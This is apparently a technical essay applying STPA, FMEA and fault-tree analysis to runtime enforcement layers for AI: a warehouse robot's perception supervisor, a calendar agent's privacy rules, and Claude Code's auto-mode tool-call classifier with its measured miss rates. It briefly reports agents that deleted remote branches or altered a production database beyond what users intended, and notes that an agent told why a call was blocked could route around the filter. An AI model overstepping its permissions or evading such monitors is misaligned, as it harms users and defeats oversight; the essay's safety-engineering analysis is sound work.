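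The third step is to find unsafe control actions by asking how each command could cause a hazard (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*).

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the robot |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No stop command, with a person inside the braking distance |
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard | The perception network passes on a confident but wrong picture of the surroundings |
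| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The robot starts again while a person is still 0.8 m away |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot stays stopped although nobody is there |

Each entry needs a context, because a stop command can be safe in one context and unsafe in another. Negri finds nine unsafe control actions, of which six belong to the motion controller, one to the planner and two to the perception network. He doubts that a traditional FMEA would have found the last two.

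In the fourth step, analysts ask why a controller would behave this way. The possible reasons listed in Thomas's *Developing STPA Scenarios* (2025) include a wrong process model, missing or late feedback, flawed decision-making, faulty sensors or actuators, and conflicting commands from another controller. In one of Negri's scenarios, a fleet grows to 50 robots in a system meant for 20, and the delay before a robot responds rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds, which adds about 32 cm to the stopping distance at 2 m/s. In another, 15 people and eight other robots are nearby, and the total delay reaches 116 milliseconds even though every component meets its own specification.

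Negri derives eight safety requirements from his scenarios. An FMEA might have produced some of them, such as a requirement to keep detecting people when one sensor fails. It would have been less likely to produce a requirement about how the network handles inputs unlike its training data, because no part has failed in that case.

Outside robotics, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a statistical model that predicts infections in premature babies, a learning system that doses insulin, and tools that generate images from text. They found that the steps work for AI with some adaptation, for instance to allow for models whose workings nobody can inspect. They did not run an FMEA on the same systems, so their study does not show whether STPA finds more hazards than FMEA.

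### From a yellow vest to the runtime supervisor

Negri traces one hazard from a worker's clothing to the design of the enforcement layer. In this scenario, some of the staff start wearing yellow vests, which were missing from the network's training data. The network misclassifies a worker with high confidence and passes the result on. The worker is inside the robot's braking distance, but the motion controller has no record of a person there and sends no stop command. The robot hits the worker, although the camera, the network's software, the motion controller and the brakes all worked as designed.

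The original design could not detect unfamiliar inputs. It also had no response between full speed and an emergency stop, and a robot that made an emergency stop for every unfamiliar input would hardly move. Negri therefore requires the robot to slow to 0.5 m/s within two seconds when the input is unfamiliar, the network's accuracy drifts or a sensor deteriorates.

This requirement led to the runtime supervisor. One part monitors the inputs and the sensors, a second chooses a response, and a third predicts what will happen next. The supervisor sits between the human operator and the navigation controller and gives the operator live measurements of the network's performance.

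Negri's documentation of this chain is incomplete and inconsistent. In the list of requirements, he links the slowdown to missing or insufficient speed reductions. He names a different requirement for the confident wrong picture, that the network detect at least 98% of hazards. He connects the slowdown to the confident wrong picture only in a summary table. That table also lists the error under a different hazard than he did earlier. A reviewer would want both problems corrected before the analysis became part of a safety argument.

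The two-second limit is a more serious problem. Suppose a worker in a yellow vest steps out from behind a shelf 1.5 m in front of a robot moving at 2 m/s. With the brakes assumed earlier, the robot can wait 1.25 seconds before braking and still slow to 0.5 m/s in time. If it waits that long, it covers about 3.4 m in the two seconds and hits the worker at full speed, yet still meets the requirement. The slowdown helps only if the monitor notices the unfamiliar input from farther away, as it might in an open aisle. STPA led Negri to a requirement that other methods might have missed, but it did not guarantee that the two-second limit was right.

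The monitor also has to detect unfamiliar inputs even when the network's confidence score is high. This may require a learned detector with its own integrity level.

The performance figures in Negri's slides are targets, not results. He wants the network to detect 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios, which allows 1,000 misses. He also wants stop commands within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases and a success rate of at least 95% for interventions. He describes the new design as meeting all eight requirements, but this claim is about the design on paper. When he presented it in March 2026, the analysis and simulations were still in progress, and nobody had run or scheduled the planned 30-day pilot with ten robots.

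### Rules for a calendar agent

A software agent's losses usually involve information or money rather than injuries, but the method hardly changes. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply it to an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar and can list events, change an event and send an email. In their example, the user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. Nobody attacks the agent and all three tools work, but it moves the meeting and reveals details of the appointment when it emails the user's colleagues about the change.

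Doshi and colleagues first ask what matters to each person the agent affects, and define a loss for each of these values. They then write a requirement to prevent each loss and a rule precise enough for a program to check.

| | The user values privacy | Other attendees value timely notice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Private information leaks | They learn of a change too late |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential details of the event, unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly tells everyone else who is attending |
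| Rule | No email may contain data that is private to its recipient | One email to every attendee must directly follow each change |

The privacy rule restricts the flow of information. It also covers anything the agent derives from private data, so rewording the appointment as "a medical matter" doesn't make it public. The rule about notice restricts the order of the agent's actions. A program outside the agent would check every tool call against both rules before it runs. The program could then block the call, require another call, let it through or ask the user.

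A filter that can only refuse calls cannot fully enforce the rule about notice. It could refuse all other calls until the emails had gone out, but if the agent changed an event and then did nothing, the filter would have no call to refuse. The enforcement layer would need a deadline, or the authority to send the emails itself.

The rules can also interfere with each other. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that forbids emails once the agent has listed the user's events. The agent normally has to list events to find a conflict, so this policy would protect the user's privacy by blocking the emails that the other attendees need. An analyst who considered only leaks would not notice this problem. STPA makes it easier to see because analysts must also ask what happens when a command is missing.

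To check the rules, Doshi and colleagues described the agent's tools, messages and steps in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of events up to a chosen size. Without the rules, it quickly found a sequence in which private data ended up in an email to an outsider. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found no violation, and useful sequences such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants were still possible.

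The check proves that the model contains no violation within the size limit, but the analyser would miss a leak that needed a longer sequence of events. The check also does not cover errors in the program that enforces the rules, because Doshi and colleagues have not built that program yet.

The proof also assumes that every piece of data has the correct label. If a tool labels the title of the medical appointment as public, the agent can email it to the whole office without breaking a rule. Doshi and colleagues reduce this danger by treating all details of an event as private to its attendees. They would also require tools to supply labels through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A company can probably trust the labels from its own tools, but it would need some form of certification for tools from elsewhere.

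Correct labels on the incoming data are not enough, because once a language model has read the calendar, any sentence it writes could depend on the private appointment. If the layer treats all these sentences as private, it also blocks harmless emails. It could instead try to work out which data influenced each sentence, but it may guess wrong, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### The layer as another controller

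Analysts who use STPA draw the enforcement layer as one more controller in the diagram of the whole system. It has a process model that can be wrong, and it can issue unsafe commands. In the earlier example of the heavily loaded robot, the layer braked as designed, but its process model contained the braking distance of an unloaded robot.

Two of Negri's unsafe control actions can occur after a layer has intervened. In one, the robot starts moving again because the network's confidence has recovered, although a person is still 0.8 m away. In the other, the robot remains stopped because the network has misclassified an object as something to avoid. To limit such problems, he requires that fewer than 2% of interventions create a new hazard. If the layer intervenes once every ten hours, that still allows a new hazard about every three weeks on each robot. Most of these might be no worse than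 a blocked aisle, but the requirement counts a collision the same way.

Controllers can also give conflicting commands, since the supervisor, the local safety logic and the operator can all affect whether the robot moves. Suppose the supervisor ends its stop because the input looks familiar again, while the local safety logic still detects a person. If the motion controller follows the latest command, the robot drives off. The designers can prevent this with a rule that the robot may move only when none of the three is commanding a stop, but they could easily miss the need for this rule if they examined each controller separately.

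The supervised controller also reacts to the layer. The pilots in Moscow made their situation worse because they didn't know that the control system had overridden them. A planner that keeps commanding full speed while the layer applies the brakes could make the robot lurch forward when the brakes release. Telling the AI component about each intervention can help, but a software agent that learns why the layer refused a call can use the explanation to find another way of doing the same thing.

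Human oversight is part of the loop too. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods to analyse a coding agent inside a generic AI company. Their diagram has three controllers: the oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team shuts the agent down too late, after it has produced harmful output. This could happen because the approval procedure is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue.

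The delays may be long. Carlucci and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI describe reviewing agents' activity after a session has ended, and they discuss a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent making a tool call every ten seconds would make 180 calls in that time. Such monitoring can help people find and repair damage but cannot prevent it, so it does not count as runtime enforcement.

Carlucci and colleagues also looked for who maintains the rules that such layers enforce. Published safety frameworks describe access controls, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes, but don't specify who writes the policies behind them. The companies may well have people who do this without naming them in public. If nobody has the job, a layer may work perfectly but apply a list of permitted commands that suited last year's agent to a more capable one.

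### Levels without probabilities

The usual objection to this view is that STPA produces a list of unsafe control actions but no probabilities, whereas each SIL is defined by a range of values for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) or the frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson accepts that STPA gives no probabilities and thinks engineers are better off without most of them. She thinks no one can accurately predict the likelihood of an accident in a new system, because past data describe older designs and people change how they use a system over time. She suggests ranking the strength of the available controls instead. The strongest controls eliminate a cause through design, followed by those that make it less common, those that detect it and limit the harm, and finally training and procedures.

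For the worker in the yellow vest, a fence that keeps people out of the robots' aisles would rank first, retraining the network on pictures of yellow vests second, the runtime supervisor third, and an instruction not to wear yellow vests fourth. The ranking is a useful reminder that an enforcement layer is seldom the strongest protection available, but it gives no basis for deciding whether the supervisor's PFH should be below 10⁻⁶ or below 10⁻⁷.

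Khlaaf's account suggests a better reply, that engineers must know which safety functions a system needs before they can assign SILs to them, and STPA is a way of finding those functions. The original analysis of the robot had one safety function, to slow or stop before reaching a person. The yellow vest adds another, to slow down when the input is unfamiliar. Analysts who had never thought of the vest could have given the first function SIL 2 and left the second out of the design.

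They can then set the levels in the usual way. If staff wear the vests every day, the new function is in high-demand mode, so nobody has to estimate how often a yellow vest appears. If the two functions split the robot's tolerable rate equally, each needs a PFH just under 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is still in the SIL 2 band.

The objection is stronger where the frequency of demands matters. If visitors in yellow vests come once every two years, the second function is in low-demand mode, and its required PFD depends on how often they come. The miss fraction also has to be measured by testing, because STPA can show that the monitor may miss an unfamiliar input but not how often it does. FMEA and fault trees are used to estimate how often the layer's hardware fails.

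People who hold this view disagree about how much a SIL achieves. Khlaaf regards rigorous development to a SIL as established good practice for software. Leveson argues that levels of rigour have no scientific basis, because almost all accidents involving software come from wrong or missing requirements, which careful programming does not correct. She describes a naval vessel whose owners ignored an STPA analysis and relied on the official risk assessment. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine, in a way that sounded to her like one of the scenarios in the analysis. This is one anecdote from STPA's inventor, but the robot example illustrates the same point. A supervisor developed to SIL 4 would still have let the robot drive into the worker if nobody had written a requirement about unfamiliar inputs.

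Integrity levels can still be useful. A supervisor with the right requirement could also let the robot drive into the worker if it had a programming error, and rigorous development is meant to prevent such errors. Leveson's argument is a good reason to do the hazard analysis before assigning a level, but it gives little reason to skip the level altogether.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody can tell when an STPA is complete. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control loops and find different hazards. A robot's operator could therefore meet the SIL of every function its analysts listed and still lack one that another team would have included. A second team could repeat the analysis without seeing the first team's results, which would give some idea of how much one team overlooks.

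## Failure mode and fault tree analysis of an enforcement layer, worked with numbers

The four views differ first on whether engineers can list an enforcement layer's failures and say how often they occur. The warehouse robot is simple enough that analyzing it can settle part of this dispute. All the inputs below are illustrative, including the robot's SIL 2 target of just under 10⁻⁶ hazardous events per hour.

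### The FMEA table

Suppose the layer has its own scanner, logic and brake circuit. Timing and configuration also need their own rows in the table, because the layer can act late or enforce the wrong limits even when all its parts work.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Means of detection | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The scanner's receiver loses sensitivity with age | The layer overlooks people in dark clothing | Built-in test against a reference target | Random |
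| Sensor | The scanner sits too high | The layer overlooks a kneeling person | Trials with a kneeling dummy | Systematic |
| Decision rule | The braking distance assumes an empty robot | A loaded robot brakes too late | Braking trials at full load | Systematic |
| Switch | The contactor that cuts drive power welds shut | The motor keeps driving | A second contact that reports the contactor's position | Random |
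| Fallback action | The brakes wear out | The robot stops too late | Stopping distance measured at every start-up | Random |
| Fallback action | The robot stops needlessly across a forklift aisle | A forklift hits it, or swerves into a person | Review of logged stops | Systematic |
| Timing | A crowded aisle produces more readings than the logic can process in time | The robot brakes too late | Watchdog with a deadline for each check | Systematic |
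| Configuration | A technician loads the speed limits of another site | The layer allows unsafe speeds | Automatic comparison with the approved settings | Systematic |

Only the three random failures have rates an engineer could look up in a manufacturer's data. The frequency of the others depends on conditions in the warehouse, such as how often people kneel in the aisles or the robot carries a full load. These failures are also harder to detect from inside the robot, since a scanner mounted at the wrong height, for instance, will pass every built-in test.

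The "effect" column is a prediction, and predictions like these are often wrong. *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (Bombarda and Conti, 2025) describes an FMEA of an electric bicycle in which 13 realistic faults were simulated, one at a time. Five of them had effects that differed from what the bicycle's engineers expected. That is one product and a small number of faults, but an electric bicycle is an ordinary machine. The robot's builders should test their table by deliberately causing the failures. For example, they could delay the layer's check by a tenth of a second, or load the wrong speed limits and see whether the comparison catches them.

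### The fault tree for "person struck"

The FMEA treats failures one at a time, while a fault tree shows which of them must occur together for someone to be hurt. An event marked AND occurs only if every event directly below it occurs, and an event marked OR occurs if at least one of them does.

- Person struck by the robot (AND)
  - The person does not get out of the way
  - The robot keeps driving toward the person (AND)
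    - The AI component gives a dangerous command
    - The layer does not stop the robot in time (OR)
      - The layer works but does not cover the case
      - The layer's hardware has already failed (OR)
        - Scanner
        - Logic
        - Brake circuit

The robot's target applies to the second level, where the robot keeps driving toward the person, so the calculation stops there. The scoring that supported SIL 2 already accounted for the person's small chance of dodging, so multiplying by it here would count it twice.

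The kneeling person, the full load, the late check and the wrong speed limits belong under "works but does not cover the case". Together they make up the miss fraction, which here includes demands on which the layer acts too late. The needless stop does not belong in this tree, because it can hurt someone without any dangerous command from the AI component.

### Missed cases against hardware failures

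*Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (Güdemann and Ortmeier, 2010) distinguishes failures that occur with a probability per demand from failures that occur at a rate over time. The robot's fault tree contains both, since a missed case has a probability per demand and a contactor welds shut at a rate per hour. An analyst therefore cannot add the two figures directly.

The AI component issues 0.1 dangerous commands per hour with a person in the path. If the enforcement layer misses a fraction m of them, the result is 0.1 × m hazardous events per hour.

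For the hardware, Lundteigen adds up the dangerous failure rates of the sensor, the logic and the final switching element, leaving out failures that the diagnostics detect in time to stop the machine. If the remaining rates are 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the scanner, 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the logic and 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ for the brake circuit, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

As with the SIL 2 target, the demand rate drops out of the hardware term, because each hardware failure leads to about one hazardous event. This assumes that the next dangerous command reveals the failure and that technicians then repair the layer. Adding the missed cases gives

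H ≈ 0.1 × m + 2 × 10⁻⁷

where H is the number of hazardous events per hour.

| Miss fraction | Events per hour from missed cases | Events per hour from hardware | One event every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 14 months |
| 0.0008% | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 114 years |
| 0 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 571 years |

A layer that catches 99% of dangerous commands still fails about a thousand times more often than the target allows. Its hardware comfortably meets SIL 2, so a buyer who looked only at the hardware figure would not see the problem. To meet the target, the layer must miss fewer than one demand in 125,000 (8 × 10⁻⁶). Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 375,000 demands without a miss.

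The formula can also guide spending. With a miss fraction of 1%, hardware ten times as reliable would make practically no difference. A better AI component could compensate for the layer's misses, but only if its dangerous commands came more than a year apart, and a component that good would hardly need the layer.

### The error of using the low-demand formula

An analyst used to chemical plants might calculate the hardware term in a way that makes it about 440 times too high. With a yearly test, a hidden failure lasts half a year on average, or 4,380 hours, so the PFD is 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 4,380 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying this by 0.1 demands per hour gives 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ hazardous events per hour.

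An analyst who made this mistake would conclude that the hardware falls short of its target by a factor of nearly 90, and might buy a second scanner and a second brake circuit. Neither would reduce the missed cases, which are the real problem.

This is the error from King's plant example on a larger scale. The factor of 440 is the number of dangerous commands in half a year, and the formula counts each one as a hazardous event. Lundteigen explains that in high-demand mode, demands reveal most hidden failures long before a scheduled test would.

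The lower figure therefore depends on somebody finding and repairing the failed layer at its first missed demand. That is a reasonable assumption if the robot hits someone. But if a picker jumps aside and goes back to work without reporting it, the layer stays broken and the next dangerous command comes about ten hours later. If staff report one near miss in five, each hardware failure leads to about five hazardous events on average, and the hardware term rises to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which equals the whole target. A robot that compares its own speed with the layer's stop commands could report such failures automatically.

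Duplicated parts also weaken the assumption. If the brake circuit has two contactors and one welds shut, the other still stops the robot. The demand succeeds without revealing the fault, so the robot may run for years with only one working contactor. The builders need a way to monitor each contactor separately. Lundteigen also recommends renewing the equipment about every ten years, even where demands reveal most failures, because parts wear out.

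### Why the order of failures matters

An ordinary AND gate gives the same output whether the switch or the controller failed first. For a protective layer, the two orders can have very different results.

*Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis* (Schilling, 2015) works through an example from the car industry. A microcontroller reads two sensors and switches on an actuator when both readings exceed a threshold. The actuator must never receive current by mistake, even briefly. A watchdog on a separate chip sends the microcontroller questions and checks the answers. If an answer is wrong, early or late, the watchdog opens an emergency switch, which cuts the power.

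Two of the dangerous failures in Schilling's table are a watchdog that fails to detect a faulty microcontroller and an emergency switch that does not open. Each matters only if it happens before the microcontroller fails. If the microcontroller fails first, the watchdog detects the fault and disables the system, and Schilling assumes that no later failure can do harm. He represents this with a priority AND gate, which requires its inputs to fail in a given order.

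The gate also changes the calculated probability. Suppose the switch and the microcontroller each have a 1% chance of failing during the car's life, independently and at constant rates. An ordinary AND gate gives a probability of one in 10,000 that both fail. The switch fails first in about half of those cases, so the dangerous sequence has a probability of about one in 20,000. An ordinary fault tree therefore overestimates this probability, but only by a factor of two.

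Güdemann and Ortmeier found the same kind of dependence on failure order with a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a model. Their system has a main processing unit, a backup and a monitor that switches between them. If the monitor and the main unit both fail, the result is dangerous only if the monitor fails first.

For the robot, the order of failures matters less than these examples suggest, because its AI component can fail repeatedly. Suppose the layer stops the robot on Tuesday after a dangerous command, and the contactor welds shut on Wednesday. If technicians have taken the robot out of service, nobody is in danger. If the robot went back to work by itself, the contactor has failed after one dangerous command but before the next. Locking the robot after every intervention would remove the danger, but a fleet of 1,000 robots would then need 100 technician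 visits an hour. A more practical measure is for the robot to check that the contactor opened before it drives off again.

*Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) warns that every watchdog has limited coverage and can itself fail, from either a design fault or a physical fault such as a lost network connection. The robot's watchdog therefore needs its own row in the FMEA and a place in the fault tree.

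### Hazards that the layer causes

Schilling counts a needless cutoff as safe because an actuator without current cannot hurt anyone. But a needless stop by the robot can be dangerous. If glare from a wet floor is mistaken for a person, the robot may brake hard in front of a forklift.

Suppose the layer stops the robot needlessly once every 20 hours, and in one of every 10,000 such stops a forklift is too close to brake in time. The result is 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ hazardous events per hour, five times the rate the operator tolerates for driving toward a person. A perfect AI component would not reduce this figure. The hazard needs its own fault tree and tolerable rate.

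The system that Güdemann and Ortmeier analysed has a similar weakness. Their program found eight pairs of failures that could leave the system without an output. In three of these pairs, the main unit and one of its sensors still work, but the monitor needlessly switches to a backup that cannot do the job. An analyst who thought of the monitor only as a protection could easily overlook these three pairs.

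Needless stops also wear out the hardware, so a decision rule that stops the system too readily can raise the failure rate of the switch it depends on. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a contactor that operates once a minute for 16 hours a day has a dangerous failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, before allowing for diagnostics. At one operation a day, the rate is 960 times lower.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which tests a monitor for a self-driving car's perception, argues that a good monitor makes the system safer without making it less available. The robot's limit of one miss in 125,000 pushes its designers strongly toward a sensitive layer that makes more needless stops, so they have to measure those stops as carefully as misses.

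### A measured miss fraction for a software agent

The same two error rates matter for a filter on an agent's tool calls. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which classifiers decide whether each action may go ahead without a person's approval. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote repository branches, and another where an agent tried to alter the structure of a production database. Both agents took more initiative than the user intended.

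The website gu-log (2026) relays Anthropic's test results for the first stage of the filter and for the whole filter.

| Test | First stage | Whole filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The whole filter blocks far fewer harmless calls than the first stage alone, but it misses about three times as many harmful ones. If an agent makes a call every ten seconds, the first stage alone would block about 31 harmless calls an hour, and the whole filter would block between one and two. Few users would tolerate 31 false blocks an hour. Even a single false block may do damage if it interrupts a set of linked database changes.

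The 17% is close to a true miss fraction because it comes from real actions. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, and a collection of known incidents leaves out those nobody noticed.

Suppose an agent attempts an overeager action once in 100 working hours, which is an invented figure. With a miss fraction of 17%, one such action gets through about every 590 hours. The confidence interval gives a range of about 330 to 1,100 hours. Hardware failures add little to this rate.

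The demand rate is harder to find than the miss fraction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the share of blocked actions stayed flat however long a session lasted. If fewer than about one call in 250 is harmful, most of the blocks are false alarms, and a steady rate of false alarms could keep that share roughly flat even if the demand rate changed.

### Lists and scores for other agents

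Researchers have also tried to list agents' failures. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) analyses 170 test episodes in which agents based on 12 models behaved unsafely. Four causes account for 143 of them:

- poor judgement about who may authorise an action (48)
- giving in to an attacker's pressure (40)
- misreading the context (29)
- failing to think through the consequences (26)

A designer can use this list to check whether a filter's rules address each cause. But the list describes the AI component's failures, not the filter's, and the proportions depend on which tests the researchers chose, as with the guardrail benchmarks.

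Severity is mostly judgement as well. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates failures by how widely the harm spreads, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting and whether anyone could notice in time. The paper acknowledges that these ratings are untested judgements. Anthropic uses a scale from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking all of a company's source code scores 10. A language model assigns the scores. The examples make the scores easier to check, but a 10 is not twice as bad as a 5, so analysts should not multiply the scores by failure rates.

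*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) measures both kinds of error. Its three guardrails, tested with six models on software that companies use, recovered 19.9% of the agents' failures and had a false positive rate of 0.5%. If every failure were a demand, the guardrails would miss about 80% of them and reduce the risk by a factor of only 1.25. The paper presents the guardrails as a proof of concept, so these results are a starting point rather than the best achievable.

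*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that there was little data on failures of agent systems in everyday use, partly because organisations worry about their reputation. An analyst can therefore draw the fault tree for such a system but has few failure rates to put in it.

### A risk score for a whole failure path

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, go further and calculate a risk score for an entire chain of failures. In one of their two examples, corrupted sensor readings contaminate a warehouse robot's data, the computation runs late, and the robot misses its deadline for stopping and moves unsafely. The other is a bank's software agent that processes loan documents.

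They model each chain as a system that jumps at random between states such as compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. From this they calculate the probability of a catastrophe within 0.75 seconds, with and without protective controls. Dividing the second probability by the first gives K, the effectiveness of the controls. The risk score is

R = F × Rᵢ × E × S × A / K

where F is the frequency of the threat, Rᵢ how reachable the system is, E how feasible the attack is, S the severity and A the amplification of the harm along the way. A small extra term covers poor record-keeping, but it hardly matters over 0.75 seconds.

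For the robot, K is 1.527 and the probability of a catastrophe is 0.506 with controls and about 0.77 without them. The controls prevent only about a third of the catastrophes, while a SIL 1 function in low-demand mode has to prevent more than 90%. The calculation uses default parameter values, so the result does not describe a real robot. Karim and colleagues say that the scores do not represent physical or financial losses and are useful only for comparison.

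Even the comparison depends heavily on the inputs. The robot scores about 2.56 million and the bank's agent about 0.97 million, a ratio of 2.65. The values chosen for severity and amplification alone give a ratio of 2.64, and the differences in the other factors almost cancel out. The detailed model of detection and containment therefore barely affects which system looks riskier, or by how much.

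Karim and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulations for each example. These show how the score varies with the assumed inputs, but more runs would not make those inputs more accurate. The formula treats the factors in the numerator as independent, a limitation they acknowledge. K also combines missed cases with slow or failed responses, so an engineer can't use it to tell whether to improve the decision rule or the brakes.

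The method is more useful for comparing controls within one system. For the robot, weakening detection and response raised the score most, which suggests examining those first. To use the method for an integrity level, engineers would have to replace the default values with measured rates, which Karim and colleagues list as future work.

### What engineers can list and what they can count

FMEA works well for the layer's hardware, where engineers can list the failures and estimate their rates. It can also uncover hazards the layer itself creates, if the analyst asks what happens when each part acts unnecessarily. The fault tree adds combinations of failures and shows which term dominates the total.

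The AI component's dangerous commands are a different case, because engineers can count them without being able to list their causes. The robot's fault tree needs only their rate, which the operator can take from logs. It therefore avoids Khlaaf's objection to fault trees, which is that nobody can enumerate the ways a learned model fails.

The missed cases are the hardest to analyze. An FMEA can list some of them, such as the kneeling person, but Güdemann and Ortmeier note that such methods reveal only the risks an engineer foresees. Neither FMEA nor fault tree analysis can put an upper limit on the miss fraction. Finding that limit takes testing, and for the robot the result determines whether the layer meets its target.

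## Whether the layer and the AI component fail independently

The robot's fault tree multiplies the rate of dangerous commands by the layer's miss fraction. This is correct only if developers measured the miss fraction in cases where the AI component had already failed. Ordinary scenes with people are easier to collect, so developers may test the layer on those instead. If they multiply that result by the AI component's failure rate, they assume the layer is no more likely than usual to miss a person whom the AI component has just missed.

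In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an imperfect AI assistant can make a laboratory safer by catching hazards that a tired researcher overlooks. In one of the paper's examples, the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the assistant misses 40%, so together they miss 8%, which is correct only if their errors are independent. If the assistant overlooks everything the researcher overlooks, they still miss 20%, and if it catches all of those hazards, they miss none. Radpour says that the benefit depends on uncorrelated errors and that people who defer to the assistant make the errors correlated.

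### Demands that defeat both

Channels, in engineering, are two systems that can each prevent the same harm. Even if two teams build their channels without talking to each other, the channels tend to fail together, because some demands are hard for everybody. Eckhardt and Lee modeled this mathematically in 1985. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended their model to teams that use different methods.

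For each demand x, let θ_A(x) be the probability that a channel built by team A's methods fails on it, and θ_B(x) the same for team B. The average of θ_A over the demands that occur in service is channel A's PFD. On any one demand, both channels fail with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

P(both fail) = PFD_A × PFD_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

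The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. Suppose two channels look for people, and glare from a wet floor affects 1% of demands.

| Demand | Share of demands | Each channel fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Glare | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| Average | | 0.6% | 0.25% |

Multiplying the two PFDs gives a joint failure rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. The true rate is 2.5 × 10⁻³, about 70 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from glare. When channel A fails, there is an 83% chance that the demand involves glare, so channel B also fails 42% of the time, compared with the 0.6% a developer would have reported after testing B on the usual mix of scenes.

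The covariance can also be negative. Suppose glare defeats only A, while a different 1% of demands, such as people in dark clothing, defeats only B. Each channel still fails 0.6% of the time, but both fail on only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of demands, less than a third of the product of their failure rates. Littlewood and Miller likewise found that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. For the robot, a layer with a different kind of sensor is therefore better than one with a second lidar of the same model.

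Experience with conventional software is encouraging but hard to quantify. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that Airbus flight controls with diverse software have flown for many years with apparently no critical failure. In experiments, separately developed programs did not fail independently, although using several of them still helped considerably on average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that the reliability of any particular pair remains difficult to determine. Failures become more dependent as difficulty varies more from demand to demand, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software*, but engineers can seldom estimate that variation.

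Strong dependence is easy to detect. If developers run both channels on the same 10,000 demands, they would see about 25 joint failures in the glare example, but none or one if the channels were independent. Confirming the low rate that independence predicts is harder because it takes about 84,000 demands without a joint failure. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) see no feasible way to validate independence at the reliability that safety systems need.

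### A layer simple enough to have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main system had to achieve a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻³. It has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The other system is hard-wired and much simpler, so assessors might accept that it probably has no design faults and estimate the probability that it does.

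Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which its design would fail. There are four combinations:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | Safe | Safe |
| A fails | Safe | Possibly unsafe |

Only one combination can lead to harm. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

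P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

One cannot simply multiply two PFDs, because a failure of A suggests that the current demand is a hard one, which makes B more likely to fail as well. Whether B contains a fault, however, does not depend on the current demand. Glare that causes A to fail, for example, cannot introduce a fault into B. A faulty B may well fail on the same demands as A, but the bound already covers this because it is calculated as if a faulty B fails whenever A does.

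For a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby replace p_A with the rate f_A at which the main system violates a safety requirement, and add a term M for failures of anything the two share:

rate of undetected violations ≤ f_A × p_B + M

They consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for simple, thoroughly verified software. Such values help a reliable main system a great deal, but they are not low enough for the warehouse robot. With 0.1 dangerous commands an hour and a p_B of 10⁻⁴, the bound is 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the robot's whole target, even if the layer shares nothing with the planner.

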